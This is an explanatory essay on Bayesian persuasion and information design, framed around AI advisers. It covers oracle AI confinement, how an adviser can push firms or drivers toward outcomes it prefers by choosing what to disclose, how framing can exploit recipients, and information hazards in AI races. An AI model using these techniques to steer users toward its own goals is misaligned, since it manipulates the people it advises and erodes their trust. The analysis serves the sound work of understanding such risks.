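# AI advisers as information designers: how far signals alone can steer a group of decision-makers

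## What an adviser can change by choosing what to tell

Information design is the part of game theory that studies how one party can influence what others do purely by choosing what they know. Kamenica (2019) compares it with the more familiar methods of changing people's incentives, for instance with payments or threats, and improving the technology that makes an action easy or hard for them. An information designer leaves everyone's options and payoffs as they were and changes only their beliefs. The standard examples involve prosecutors, lobbyists and bank regulators, but the theory applies equally well to an AI system that gives advice, reports or forecasts.

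AI safety researchers call a system that only provides information an oracle. The wiki entry *Oracle AI* on the discussion forum LessWrong credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that can act on the world only by answering questions, and examined it as a way to control a system far more capable than its makers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 15*, compares the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range goals on its own. A genie looks more dangerous than an oracle, and anyone planning to confine a genie might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

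None of these authors thought the restriction made the system harmless. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed that the box around the AI works perfectly and pointed out that the AI still affects the world through its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a deliberately non-agentic "Scientist AI", concedes the same about its own design, because users act on the answers they receive.

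Armstrong and O'Rourke were mainly worried about an oracle that tricks or bribes its way out. But an adviser could achieve a good deal without any trickery, even if the people it advises knew exactly how it chose its messages and drew the correct conclusions from them. The case of a single firm making a single decision is enough to show this.

### One firm, one adviser

A firm has to decide whether to invest. Whether investing is profitable depends on the state, a fact the firm does not know for certain, which here is either good or bad. Investing earns 0.5 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, while staying out earns 0. The firm's prior, meaning its probabilities before it hears anything, is one half for each state. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, use a general version of this example in which the adviser is a government that wants the firm to invest whatever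 the state. An AI system trained to raise investment would face the same problem.

Without advice the firm stays out, because investing would earn it ½ × 0.5 − ½ × 1 = −0.25 on average.

The adviser can now send the firm a signal, following a signalling rule that sets the probability of each signal in each state. The theory's central assumption is commitment, meaning that the adviser chooses its rule before the state is settled and must then follow it, and that the firm (the recipient) knows the rule. After receiving a signal, the firm uses Bayes' rule to update its prior to a posterior, its new probabilities for the two states, and takes the action that does best under them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) lays out the same steps for recipients that are AI systems, so the firm's manager need not be human.

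The adviser only needs signals that depend on the state and, as Bergemann and Morris stress, does not have to know the state itself. A doctor is in this position when choosing a diagnostic test without knowing what the patient has, and so is a system that decides which evidence to collect.

Under full disclosure, the adviser reports the state, and the firm invests in the good state and stays out in the bad one. It therefore invests half the time and earns ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. The adviser can do better by revealing less.

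Suppose it sends only two signals, "invest" and "stay out". Write g for the probability that it sends "invest" in the good state, and b for the same probability in the bad state. The firm will follow the recommendation to invest only if doing so pays on average, given everything the recommendation reveals:

½ × g × 0.5 − ½ × b × 1 ≥ 0, which simplifies to b ≤ g/2.

This is an obedience constraint, which requires that following a recommendation be the recipient's best choice. A matching constraint applies to "stay out", but it holds here because the firm would stay out anyway. The adviser's objective rises with both g and b, so the adviser sets g = 1 and then raises b as far as the constraint allows, to ½. It always recommends investment in the good state and recommends it half the time in the bad one.

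| Signalling rule | "Invest" in the good state | "Invest" in the bad state | How often the firm invests | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | – | – | 0% | 0 |
| Full disclosure | always | never | 50% | 0.25 |
| Adviser's best rule | always | half the time | 75% | 0 |

When the firm hears "invest" under the adviser's best rule, the probability of the good state is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. Investing then earns an average of ⅔ × 0.5 − ⅓ × 1 = 0, so the firm is indifferent, and the model assumes that it breaks the tie in the adviser's favour. This assumption has little effect on the result, because if the adviser lowers b from 0.50 to 0.49, the firm strictly prefers to invest when it hears "invest" and does so 74.5% of the time instead of 75%.

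The adviser says "invest" for the good cases and for as many bad ones as the firm will tolerate. This is not lying, because the firm correctly understands that "invest" means a two-thirds chance of the good state.

The adviser can influence the firm as much with two signals as with more. If it used twenty kinds of market report, some would lead the firm to invest and the rest would lead it to stay out. The adviser could replace every report in the first group with "invest" and every report in the second with "stay out". The firm's best response is the same for every report in a group, so it is also the best response to the pooled message, and the firm behaves exactly as before. With one recipient, it is therefore enough to study recommendations that the recipient is willing to follow.

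### Beliefs have to average out

The adviser cannot do better than 75%, and the reason applies well beyond this firm. Under the adviser's best rule, the firm's posterior is two thirds on 75% of occasions and zero on the other 25%. The average is 0.75 × ⅔ + 0.25 × 0 = ½, which is the prior. The average posterior must equal the prior for any recipient who updates correctly, because a recipient who expected to become more optimistic on average should be more optimistic already.

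Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) built their model in *Bayesian Persuasion* on this fact. If τ(μ) is the probability that the signalling rule leads to posterior μ, and μ₀ is the prior, then the sum of μ × τ(μ) over all possible posteriors must equal μ₀. They also proved the converse, that for any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signalling rule produces it. Under that rule, in a given state, the adviser sends the signal for posterior μ with probability μ(state) × τ(μ) / μ₀(state). For the signal "invest" in the bad state, this gives ⅓ × ¾ ÷ ½ = ½, as before.

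The firm invests only when its posterior is at least ⅔. If it invests with probability P, those posteriors contribute at least ⅔ × P to the average posterior, which must equal the prior of ½. So P can be at most ¾.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give a geometric method for the general case. It starts with a graph that plots the adviser's payoff, once the recipient has acted, against the recipient's posterior. For the firm, the payoff is 0 for every belief below two thirds and 1 from there on. The concave envelope is the lowest concave curve that lies nowhere below this graph, like a string pulled tight over the top of it. For the firm, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief two thirds, then stays flat. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the envelope's height at the prior is the most the adviser can get from any signalling rule. For the firm, that height is 0.75 at a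 prior of one half. The adviser gains from sending signals exactly when the envelope lies above the graph at the prior, and the best rule then creates the two posteriors where the straight segment above the prior meets the graph.

"Bayesian Persuasion" uses a prosecutor and a judge as its leading example. The judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the result, whatever it is. His best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. The judge therefore convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and why the prosecutor chose that investigation.

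Both examples depend on a threshold. The firm already stays out at a belief of one half, so pushing its belief down to zero doesn't change its action, and the averaging condition then lets the adviser raise the firm's belief in other cases. Where the recipient's action responds smoothly to its belief, the adviser can have much less influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a lobbyist who commissions studies for a politician, who sets a policy equal to her best estimate of the right one. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the right policy and some extreme target, with weight α on the right policy. Since the politician's estimates must average to her prior estimate, no study can shift her average policy. A study can only change how closely the policy follows the facts. The lobbyist therefore commissions a fully revealing study if α is above one half and no study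 if it is below, however extreme his target is. So an adviser with badly skewed goals may still do best to tell all it knows. In their terms, the adviser does best to disclose everything if its payoff is convex in the recipient's beliefs, and nothing if it is concave.

### Why the firm cannot lose, and when it can

Advice designed entirely to serve the adviser left the firm with an average payoff of 0, the same as with no advice. The firm could not have done worse, because any recipient can ignore its signals, take the action it would have taken anyway, and earn the no-advice payoff. A recipient who understands the rule departs from that action only when the signal makes another action at least as good, so the advice cannot lower its average payoff.

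This guarantee holds only on average. Under the adviser's best rule, the firm still makes a losing investment on a quarter of all occasions. The guarantee also compares the advice only with silence. The firm gets 0.25 less than it would under full disclosure, so a firm that pays for an honest report and instead receives advice under this rule has reason to complain.

The guarantee also depends on the recipient reading the signals correctly. A naive firm that took "invest" as proof of the good state would invest whenever it heard the word, so the adviser would send it every time and the firm would lose 0.25 on average. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats an algorithm's choice of what to reveal to a person as a signalling rule, and models naive and sophisticated recipients separately for this kind of reason. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest using this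 as a test of rationality, since people who are systematically harmed by persuasion are probably not fully rational.

An adviser can also use wording to get around the guarantee. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) adds framing to the model, meaning wording that can move a recipient's belief in ways Bayes' rule would not justify. Suppose an opening paragraph raises the firm's starting belief in the good state by ten points, to 60%, when the true probability is still 50%. The adviser can now send "invest" in the bad state 75% of the time, and the firm will follow the advice because it expects to break even. It ends up investing 87.5% of the time and losing 0.125 on average.

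Even a recipient without this weakness may find the updating too hard. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that exact Bayesian updating becomes intractable when signals are free-form text, which is how language models usually give advice. It seems safest to apply the guarantee only to simple, repeated, well-documented signals, such as ratings, alerts and yes-or-no recommendations, and to leave open whether it holds for conversation.

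The other doubtful assumption is commitment. Without it, the adviser in the example would send "invest" in both states, the word would carry no information, and the firm would never invest. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser who can commit always gains at least as much as it would in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. Their results therefore give an upper limit on what an adviser can gain by sending signals to a rational recipient, even when the adviser cannot commit.

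They argue that commitment is a fair approximation in several settings, such as when the law requires disclosure, a school fixes its grading policy in advance, or researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. The approximation fits AI advisers less well. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that language models usually give advice after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a signalling policy that outsiders can verify, so it uses a model of cheap talk, in which the adviser can send any message without penalty and is not bound by any rule. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) keeps the commitment model and builds a benchmark of persuasive skill on it. Both choices have some merit. A deployed model with frozen weights and settings does follow a kind of fixed rule, since the same input always produces the same distribution of outputs. But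 recipients do not know the rule and have no assurance that the developer will not change it. A firm that has logged a few thousand recommendations and checked how they turned out is much closer to the commitment model than a person asking a chatbot one question.

### A recipient that already knows something

So far the firm has had no evidence of its own. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) covers the case where it does. The paper's example is a regulator who wants to stop a depositor from running on a bank, but the algebra is identical, so we will keep using the firm. Before any advice arrives, the firm makes its own reading of the state, which is correct with probability q. Suppose for now that the adviser can see this reading and tailor its recommendation to it.

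Suppose q = 0.8. If the firm's reading is good, its belief in the good state is 80%, above the two-thirds threshold, so the adviser tells it to invest. If the reading is bad, the belief is 20%. The adviser can then always recommend investment in the good state, but at most one time in eight in the bad state, or the firm will ignore the recommendation. The firm invests 65% of the time overall, compared with 50% on its own evidence. The adviser therefore adds 15 percentage points, down from 75 when the firm had no evidence of its own.

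| Accuracy of the firm's own reading (q) | Investment without advice | Most the adviser can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 0% | 75% |
| 60% | 0% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

In the 60% row, the firm's reading is right 60% of the time, which is real evidence, but it does not reduce the adviser's reach at all. The firm would stay out after either reading, so the evidence never changes its default choice, and the adviser can design its rule to account for the reading. With these payoffs, the evidence limits the adviser only once q exceeds two thirds, when a good reading alone is enough to make the firm invest. A little independent knowledge may therefore protect a recipient much less than the recipient expects.

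In general, giving the firm more evidence of its own does not let the adviser reach any new outcomes, because the adviser could already have supplied that evidence. The extra evidence also tightens the firm's obedience constraints. Bergemann and Morris state that the set of outcomes the adviser can reach shrinks in every decision problem if and only if the recipient has more information in the sense of the statistician David Blackwell. One source is more informative than another in this sense if adding noise to it could reproduce the other.

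All this assumed an adviser that sees the firm's private reading. One that cannot see it has to send the same signals whether the reading is good or bad. With q = 0.8, its best rule is to send a strong signal 30% of the time and a weak signal otherwise. The firm invests after a strong signal even if its own reading was bad, but after a weak signal only if its reading was good. Investment then comes to 58%, so the adviser loses nearly half of its 15 points by not seeing the reading. Asking the firm to report its reading would not help in this example.

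### More than one recipient

A widely used AI adviser rarely advises just one firm. Kamenica and Gentzkow identify two cases in which their method extends to many recipients with little change. In the first, each recipient cares only about its own action and the state, and the adviser's payoff is a sum across recipients, so the adviser can treat each recipient as a separate problem. In the second, the adviser can send only public signals, which everyone sees. All recipients then share the same posterior, and the adviser can work out what the group will do at each possible posterior.

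The method fails when recipients care about each other's actions and the adviser can send each of them a private signal, because a recipient's belief about the state is then not enough to predict what it will do. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of an auction, where a bidder with a given estimate of an item's value may bid differently depending on how much she thinks the adviser has told her rivals. Each recipient has to infer from its own signal what signals the others received and how they will respond. Obedience constraints still describe what the adviser can achieve. Economists call a pattern of states and actions that satisfies all of them a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

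With several decision-makers, the guarantee that advice won't leave a recipient worse off also fails, even when every signal is public. That guarantee held because the recipient could ignore the advice. A firm whose profits depend on its competitor can still do so, but the competitor may act on the advice it received, so the firm can't return to the situation in which neither had any.

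## Two firms that take advice from the same system

A second firm now faces the same investment decision as the first and takes advice from the same AI system. Each firm still earns 0.5 by investing in the good state and loses 1 by investing in the bad one, and the two states are still equally likely. Each firm now also receives an extra payoff e if both invest. Bergemann and Morris use this game to show what changes when an adviser has more than one recipient.

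If e is positive, the two investments are strategic complements, meaning that each firm gains more from investing when the other also invests. An example is a maker of electric lorries and a builder of charging stations. If e is negative, the investments are strategic substitutes, as when two firms add capacity to the same market. In both cases the adviser maximizes the sum of the two firms' probabilities of investing, with no extra weight on their investing together.

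Without advice, neither firm invests, at least for the values of e used below. Even with e = 0.2 and the other firm certain to invest, a firm that invested would earn ½ × 0.7 − ½ × 0.8 = −0.05 on average.

### Recommendations that both firms will follow

Each firm's payoff now depends on what the other firm hears and does, so the adviser's signalling rule has to give a probability for each pair of recommendations in each state. With four pairs and two states, the rule consists of eight probabilities.

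The firms are identical, so the adviser can restrict itself to rules that treat them alike. (If a rule favoured one firm, the adviser could toss a coin in secret to decide which firm gets which role, and total investment would stay the same.) Four numbers then describe the rule. Write p_G for the probability that a given firm hears "invest" in the good state and r_G for the probability that both firms hear it, with p_B and r_B for the same probabilities in the bad state. A firm that hears "invest" will obey if

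½ × 0.5 × p_G − ½ × p_B + ½ × e × (r_G + r_B) ≥ 0,

and a firm that hears "stay out" will obey if

½ × 0.5 × (1 − p_G) − ½ × (1 − p_B) + ½ × e × (p_G − r_G + p_B − r_B) ≤ 0.

The last bracket in the second constraint covers the occasions on which this firm hears "stay out" while the other hears "invest".

A rule that satisfies every constraint of this kind is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris define it for any finite number of recipients, actions and states. Let σ(a | θ) be the probability that the adviser recommends the combination of actions a in state θ. For every recipient i, every action a_i that the adviser might recommend to it and every alternative a_i′, the rule must satisfy

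Σ ψ(θ) × σ(a_i, a_−i | θ) × [u_i(a_i, a_−i, θ) − u_i(a_i′, a_−i, θ)] ≥ 0.

The sum runs over all states and all actions a_−i of the other recipients, ψ is the prior, and u_i is recipient i's payoff. If everyone already knows the state, the adviser can only coordinate what people do, and the definition reduces to correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

The constraints and the adviser's average payoff are all linear in the probabilities σ, so the adviser's problem is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. The constraints don't depend on the adviser's goal, so an auditor who knew the firms' payoffs but not that goal could still compute every outcome that any adviser might bring about. Bergemann and Morris give this use of the theory, which doesn't require an actual adviser, at least as much weight as solving the adviser's problem.

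### Public signals for complements, private signals for substitutes

In the good state the adviser does best to recommend investment to both firms, so p_G = r_G = 1. A firm that hears "stay out" then knows that the state is bad and obeys. Only the first constraint matters, and it simplifies to

p_B ≤ 0.5 + e + e × r_B.

With e = 0.2, this becomes p_B ≤ 0.7 + 0.2 × r_B. The adviser does best when r_B is as large as possible, and its maximum is p_B, reached when both firms always hear the same thing. That gives p_B = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. One public signal is enough to achieve this, and each firm invests 93.75% of the time, compared with 75% for a firm alone.

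With e = −0.2, the constraint is p_B ≤ 0.3 − 0.2 × r_B, so the adviser does best with r_B = 0. In the bad state it recommends investment to the first firm alone 30% of the time, to the second alone 30% of the time, and to neither 40% of the time, which gives p_B = 0.30. If a public signal leads both firms to invest together, r_B must equal p_B, and the highest possible p_B falls to 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. A public signal could also lead only one firm to invest, but with these payoffs the adviser gains nothing from that.

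Bergemann and Morris derive the same formulas, p_B = (x + e)/(1 − e) for complements and x + e for substitutes, where x is the gain in the good state. Their printed side condition for substitutes appears to be an error, because it would make the probability that neither firm invests in the bad state, 1 − 2(x + e), zero or negative. The formula requires x + e to be at most one half, so that the adviser can avoid telling both firms to invest at once in the bad state. That requirement is met here, where x + e is 0.3.

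| How the adviser links the two recommendations in the bad state | p_B with e = 0.2 | p_B with e = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms always hear the same | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| A separate random draw for each firm | 0.842 | 0.284 |
| As little overlap as possible | 0.833 | 0.300 |

The adviser cares whether the firms invest together only because this changes how much a firm loses by following a bad recommendation. A firm that does so loses 1 if it invests alone. With complements, it loses only 0.8 if the other firm makes the same mistake, so the adviser can give more bad recommendations that the firms will still follow if it makes their mistakes coincide. With substitutes, each firm loses 1.2 when they make the same mistake, so the adviser does better to spread the mistakes out. Bergemann and Morris call this an instrumental preference over correlation. An adviser that valued joint investment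 for its own sake could want public signals in both cases.

The private rule works only if the firms don't share their messages. Both firms receive "invest" at the same time only in the good state, so comparing messages would reveal the state exactly.

The choice between public and private signals changes p_B by about five percentage points at most, and total investment by half of that. Which equilibrium the firms play matters much more to the adviser.

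### When the firms expect the worst

The calculation for e = 0.2 assumed that each firm expects the other to follow its recommendation. Suppose instead that p_B = 0.875 and a firm hears the public signal "invest" but expects the other to stay out. Its belief in the good state is 1/1.875, or 53%, and investing alone would lose it 0.2 on average, so it stays out. The other firm reasons the same way. "Neither invests" is therefore also an equilibrium after this signal, and if the firms play it, the adviser gets no investment.

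The firms also have little reason to prefer the adviser's equilibrium. The best rule makes them exactly indifferent, so their average payoff is 0 whether both invest when the signal is "invest" or neither ever invests.

To guarantee investment, the public signal must make investing worthwhile even for a firm that expects to be alone. That requires 0.5 − p_B > 0, so p_B can go up to just under 0.5, the same limit as for a single firm, and the complementarity no longer helps the adviser. The limits below need the same small margin. This problem does not arise with substitutes, because a firm is more willing to invest when it expects the other to stay out.

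Private signals recover part of the loss. In a simple scheme, the adviser recommends investment to firm A half the time in the bad state, so A follows the recommendation whatever it expects B to do. The adviser then recommends investment to B on all those occasions and on some others, up to 80% of the time in the bad state. B can count on A to follow its recommendation, and B breaks even: ½ × 0.7 − ½ × 0.5 × 0.8 − ½ × 0.3 × 1 = 0. The average p_B across the two firms is 0.65.

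The adviser can do slightly better if neither firm knows whether it comes first. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, worked out exactly what an adviser can guarantee when each recipient chooses between two actions and the actions are complements. Their condition is called sequential obedience. By default, nobody invests, and the adviser invites recipients to invest in some order, which may be random and may depend on the state. Each recipient does not know its place in the order, so it averages over the places it might have. On average, it must strictly gain by accepting even if it expects only those invited before it to accept.

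For the two firms, let the adviser invite both in the good state and both with probability p in the bad state, in either order with equal chance. A firm is first half the time, and then counts on nobody. It is second the other half, and then counts on its partner. So it needs

½ × (½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.7) − ½ × p × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8) > 0,

or 0.3 − 0.45p > 0, which means p < 2/3. The adviser can guarantee any probability below two thirds. A firm that knew it was first would refuse at any p above 0.5, and one that knew it was second would accept up to 0.875. By hiding the order, the adviser uses the slack in the second position to cover the shortfall in the first.

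No other rule guarantees more total investment. Morris and colleagues show that, under convexity conditions that this game meets, an adviser facing the worst equilibrium does best by getting either everyone or no one to invest. The limit on p then comes from adding up the firms' gains as they switch to investing one after the other. The total is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 in the good state and −1 − 0.8 = −1.8 in the bad state. The average must not fall below zero, so 1.2 ≥ 1.8p, which again gives two thirds. The same method matches the result in the paper's own example, where investing costs one firm 7 and the other 8, and each gains 3 if the other invests and a further 9 in the good state. The totals are 2 + 4 = 6 in the good state and −7 − 5 = −12 in the bad state, so p can be at most one half. In that example, the adviser gets an average of 1.5 firms to invest under the worst equilibrium, compared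 with 1.9 if it could count on its preferred equilibrium.

| Advice to the two firms, with e = 0.2 | p_B (average) | How often a firm invests | Average payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public signal, adviser's preferred equilibrium | 0.875 | 93.75% | 0 |
| Public signal, guaranteed | 0.5 | 75% | 0.15 |
| Private signals, firm A always first, guaranteed | 0.65 | 82.5% | 0.075 |
| Private signals, hidden order, guaranteed | 0.667 | 83.3% | 0.083 |

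The firms earn more in every guaranteed case than in the adviser's preferred one. An adviser that has to overcome their pessimism must give them better information, so the firms benefit here from being hard to coordinate.

### How staggered signals work

Sequential obedience is a condition on an imagined order of invitations, and the firms can receive their real messages at the same moment. To turn the order into messages, Morris and colleagues have the adviser draw a random starting number and send the firms consecutive whole numbers, with the lower number going to the firm that comes first in the order. Each firm sees only its own number. In a small fraction of good states, both firms instead receive a 1. A firm that sees a 1 is therefore nearly certain that the state is good, and it invests regardless of what the other does. A firm that sees a 2 knows that the other has either a 1 or a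 3, with roughly equal chances. It can count on a partner with a 1 to invest, so it is in the position that sequential obedience describes, and it invests too. A firm that sees a 3 can then count on a partner with a 2 to invest, and so on.

To give the chain a starting point, Morris and colleagues assume that in at least one state investing pays whatever the others do, as it does here in the good state. They prove that, with this assumption, their condition is close to exact. The argument starts with any set of signals and no firm investing. Firms then switch to investing one at a time, whenever switching is strictly better given who has already switched. The process stops at the worst equilibrium, and the order in which firms switched satisfies sequential obedience. Any outcome that an adviser can guarantee must therefore satisfy the condition.

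An endless supply of numbers is not essential. Zeng (2026), in *Persuasion of interacting receivers*, gives a scheme for Morris and colleagues' example in which each firm can receive only two kinds of invitation. Recomputed for the two firms here, with "strong" and "weak" as names for the invitations, it looks like this:

| Message to A | Message to B | Probability in the good state | Probability in the bad state |
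|---|---|---|---|
| strong | weak | 5/9 | 5/18 |
| weak | strong | 4/9 | 4/18 |
| weak | weak | 0 | 3/18 |
| stay out | stay out | 0 | 6/18 |

A firm that receives a strong invitation puts the probability of the good state at two thirds and is willing to invest alone. Firm B can therefore rely on firm A to invest whenever A's invitation is strong, so B breaks even by investing on a weak invitation: 5/9 × 0.7 − 5/18 × 0.8 − 3/18 × 1 = 0. Since B now invests on either kind of invitation, A also breaks even by investing on a weak one: 4/9 × 0.7 − 7/18 × 0.8 = 0. The adviser lowers the bad-state probabilities a little to make each step strictly profitable. Both firms invest in 12 of every 18 bad states, the limit of two thirds.

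If the adviser replaced "strong" and "weak" with plain "invest", the guarantee would disappear. Each firm would assign the good state a 60% probability and expect to lose 0.1 by investing alone, so "neither invests" would be an equilibrium again. An adviser with one recipient could merge all messages that led to the same action and lose nothing, but with several recipients, the discarded detail may be what rules out the bad equilibrium. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves a general version of this result. When recipients are uncertain about the state, plain recommendations are enough in every game only for an adviser that assumes its preferred equilibrium. An adviser that gives any weight to worse equilibria will need more detailed messages in some games.

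Mathevet, Perego and Taneva studied the worst-equilibrium problem before Morris and colleagues. Bergemann and Morris describe their approach as maxmin information design, in which the adviser picks the signals and the recipients then play whichever equilibrium is worst for the adviser. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva work directly with what each player believes about the state, what it believes about the other's beliefs, and so on. They used this method to solve a two-player investment game that, according to Morris and colleagues, is a symmetric version of the example with costs of 7 and 8. For two identical firms, the adviser can induce joint investment up to the same limit under both methods. Sequential obedience uses a finite linear program instead of an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, and it also handles larger groups and firms with different costs.

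Morris and colleagues suggest one reason real recipients might play the worst equilibrium, because people often treat what they did before as the default and switch only when switching is clearly better. If neither firm was investing before the advice arrived, the default is to stay out. Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, apply the idea to groups of software agents and argue that cautious play is typical of distributed systems, but they assume this behaviour and do not test it on actual agents.

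Two calculations show how much can depend on the choice of equilibrium. In the first, three agents decide whether to vaccinate. An adviser that checks only ordinary obedience recommends vaccination in every state and predicts a welfare score of 9, but cautious agents would all decline, giving a score of 0. Private invitations in random order achieve 8.05, while the same recommendations sent publicly would again score 0. In the second, ten agents consider a new technology whose value depends on how ready the market is, on a scale from 0.01 to 1. The ordinary design recommends adoption at every readiness above 0.28 and fails with cautious agents, while the cautious design waits until about 0.56. The two designs coincide when the cost of adoption is very low or very high, so the choice of equilibrium matters only at intermediate costs.

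An adviser that can keep talking may not need private messages. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies public information that arrives while the players are still acting. The adviser stays silent as long as everyone does what it wants, and releases new, inconclusive evidence if they start to lose confidence. The paper shows that this policy makes the adviser's preferred equilibrium the only one, and that the adviser never has a reason to abandon the policy later. This would not help with two firms that each decide once, at the same moment, but an AI system that advises the same companies every week may be able to guarantee more than the lower limits in the table.

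### Advice that leaves both firms worse off

A single firm can never lose on average from advice it understands, but two firms can. In one example, e is 0, so neither firm's investment changes what the other gains by investing. But each firm loses 0.2 whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself, perhaps because the other takes its customers.

A firm suffers this loss whichever action it takes, so the loss cancels out of the obedience constraints and doesn't affect what either firm does. (Farhadi and Chli allow for such a term in their agents' payoffs, and it cancels there too.) The adviser can therefore use its best rule for a single firm, which is to recommend investment always in the good state and half the time in the bad one. Both firms obey, and each invests 75% of the time. On average, each earns 0 from its own investments and loses 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 from the other's.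 Without the adviser, neither would invest, and each would earn 0.

Ignoring the advice would not help either firm, because the other would go on investing and the loss of 0.15 would remain.

Under this rule a firm is indifferent between obeying and ignoring the advice, but the harm remains even when firms strictly prefer to obey. Suppose the adviser recommends investment in only 40% of bad states. A firm that follows the advice then earns 0.05 on its own investments, but it invests 70% of the time and so costs the other firm 0.14.

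| | The other firm follows its advice | The other firm ignores its advice |
|---|---|---|
| This firm follows its advice | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| This firm ignores its advice | −0.14 | 0 |

Each firm does better by following its advice, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither followed it, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. They could agree to cancel their subscriptions, but each would then gain by secretly renewing.

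In this example the harm comes from the adviser's push for more investment. Full disclosure would leave each firm with 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is better than no advice, and the firms lose only when the adviser recommends investment in more than a quarter of bad states. But if the damage from the other firm's investment is 0.6 instead of 0.2, each firm gets 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05 even under full disclosure, so a truthful adviser with no agenda would leave both firms worse off than no advice.

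### Information about rivals in a race to build AI

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether accurate information could do this kind of damage among AI developers. In its model, competitors race to implement a powerful technology that may cause a disaster affecting all of them, and each chooses how to trade safety against performance in the race. The paper works out the equilibria under three assumptions about capabilities: nobody knows them, each competitor knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's.

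Publishing capabilities has two opposing effects. If competitors learn that they are far apart, they may compete less, which lowers risk, but if they learn that they are close, each may cut corners on safety to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) had found in an earlier model that public information was more dangerous than private. In the newer paper, this holds only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance brings a much larger chance of winning. In less decisive races, the first effect outweighs the second, and publishing capabilities makes the participants better off.

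More decisive races are also at least as dangerous as less decisive ones for most parameter values. Under all three assumptions, risk is higher when the eventual loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. The paper attributes this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the harm.

The model compares three fixed arrangements and does not identify the best signalling rule. An adviser would have other options, but not all of them would work. For example, an adviser that reported capabilities only when the gap between competitors was wide would still produce the dangerous effect along with the calming one, because competitors who knew the rule would take silence to mean that they were close. To prevent that, the adviser would also have to stay silent about some wide gaps, much as the investment adviser mixes bad cases in with the good ones, and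 would lose some of the calming effect.

The effect of information also depends on what it is about. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that have agreed to pace their development. A firm's internal progress becomes visible to its rivals, and starts to produce profits and risk, only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Earlier disclosure might help sustain such an agreement, but in a highly decisive race with no agreement, news that two rivals are level would push both to take more risk.

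## Drivers who receive route recommendations

Even without an adviser, drivers delay each other because each one takes the road that looks fastest and ignores the effect on everyone else. A navigation system can reduce this delay by withholding some of its information and sending different drivers different recommendations.

Suppose a large number of drivers choose between two roads. Road B always takes one hour. Road A takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, plus two more hours if there has been an accident. Accidents happen on half of all days, and drivers must choose before they can see whether there has been one. In equilibrium, no driver can expect to save time by switching roads.

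Without information, drivers expect an average travel time of x + 1 on road A. That is never less than the travel time of 1 on road B, so everyone takes B. If everyone knows the state, they all take B after an accident, and their travel time is again 1. On a clear day, road A is faster than B until every driver is on it, so everyone takes A and the travel time is still 1.

No other public signal does better. Suppose a signal leaves all drivers believing that the probability of an accident is m, so that road A costs x + 2m. If m is at least one half, everyone stays on B, which costs 1. If m is lower, drivers move to A until x = 1 − 2m, when both roads cost 1.

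### Sending half the drivers each way

If a share x of drivers takes A on a clear day, the average cost across all drivers is x × x + (1 − x) × 1, or 1 − x(1 − x). This is lowest when half of them take A, which gives 0.75. After an accident, the average cost is lowest when nobody takes A, which gives 1. Clear days and accidents are equally likely, so the lowest possible average over both is 0.875.

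The adviser can reach it with private recommendations. On a clear day it sends "A" to a randomly chosen half of the drivers and "B" to the rest, and after an accident it sends "B" to everyone. Both obedience constraints hold:

- A driver who hears "A" knows that the road is clear. Road A costs 0.5 and road B costs 1.
- A driver who hears "B" puts the probability of a clear road at (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1), or one third. Road A would cost ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 2 = 1.5 on average, and road B costs 1.

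The driver who hears "B" has reason to follow the advice whether or not the other drivers follow theirs. Even if road A were otherwise empty, it would cost an average of ⅔ × 2 = 1.33. Unlike the two firms with complementary investments, these drivers can't get stuck in an equilibrium that the adviser didn't want. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021) prove that, in congestion games that meet a convexity condition, an adviser can fully implement any outcome that satisfies the obedience constraints, so it need not worry about which equilibrium the drivers will play.

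No driver is worse off on any day under this scheme than under full disclosure. On clear days, half the drivers have a travel time of 0.5 instead of 1, and everyone else's travel time is still 1.

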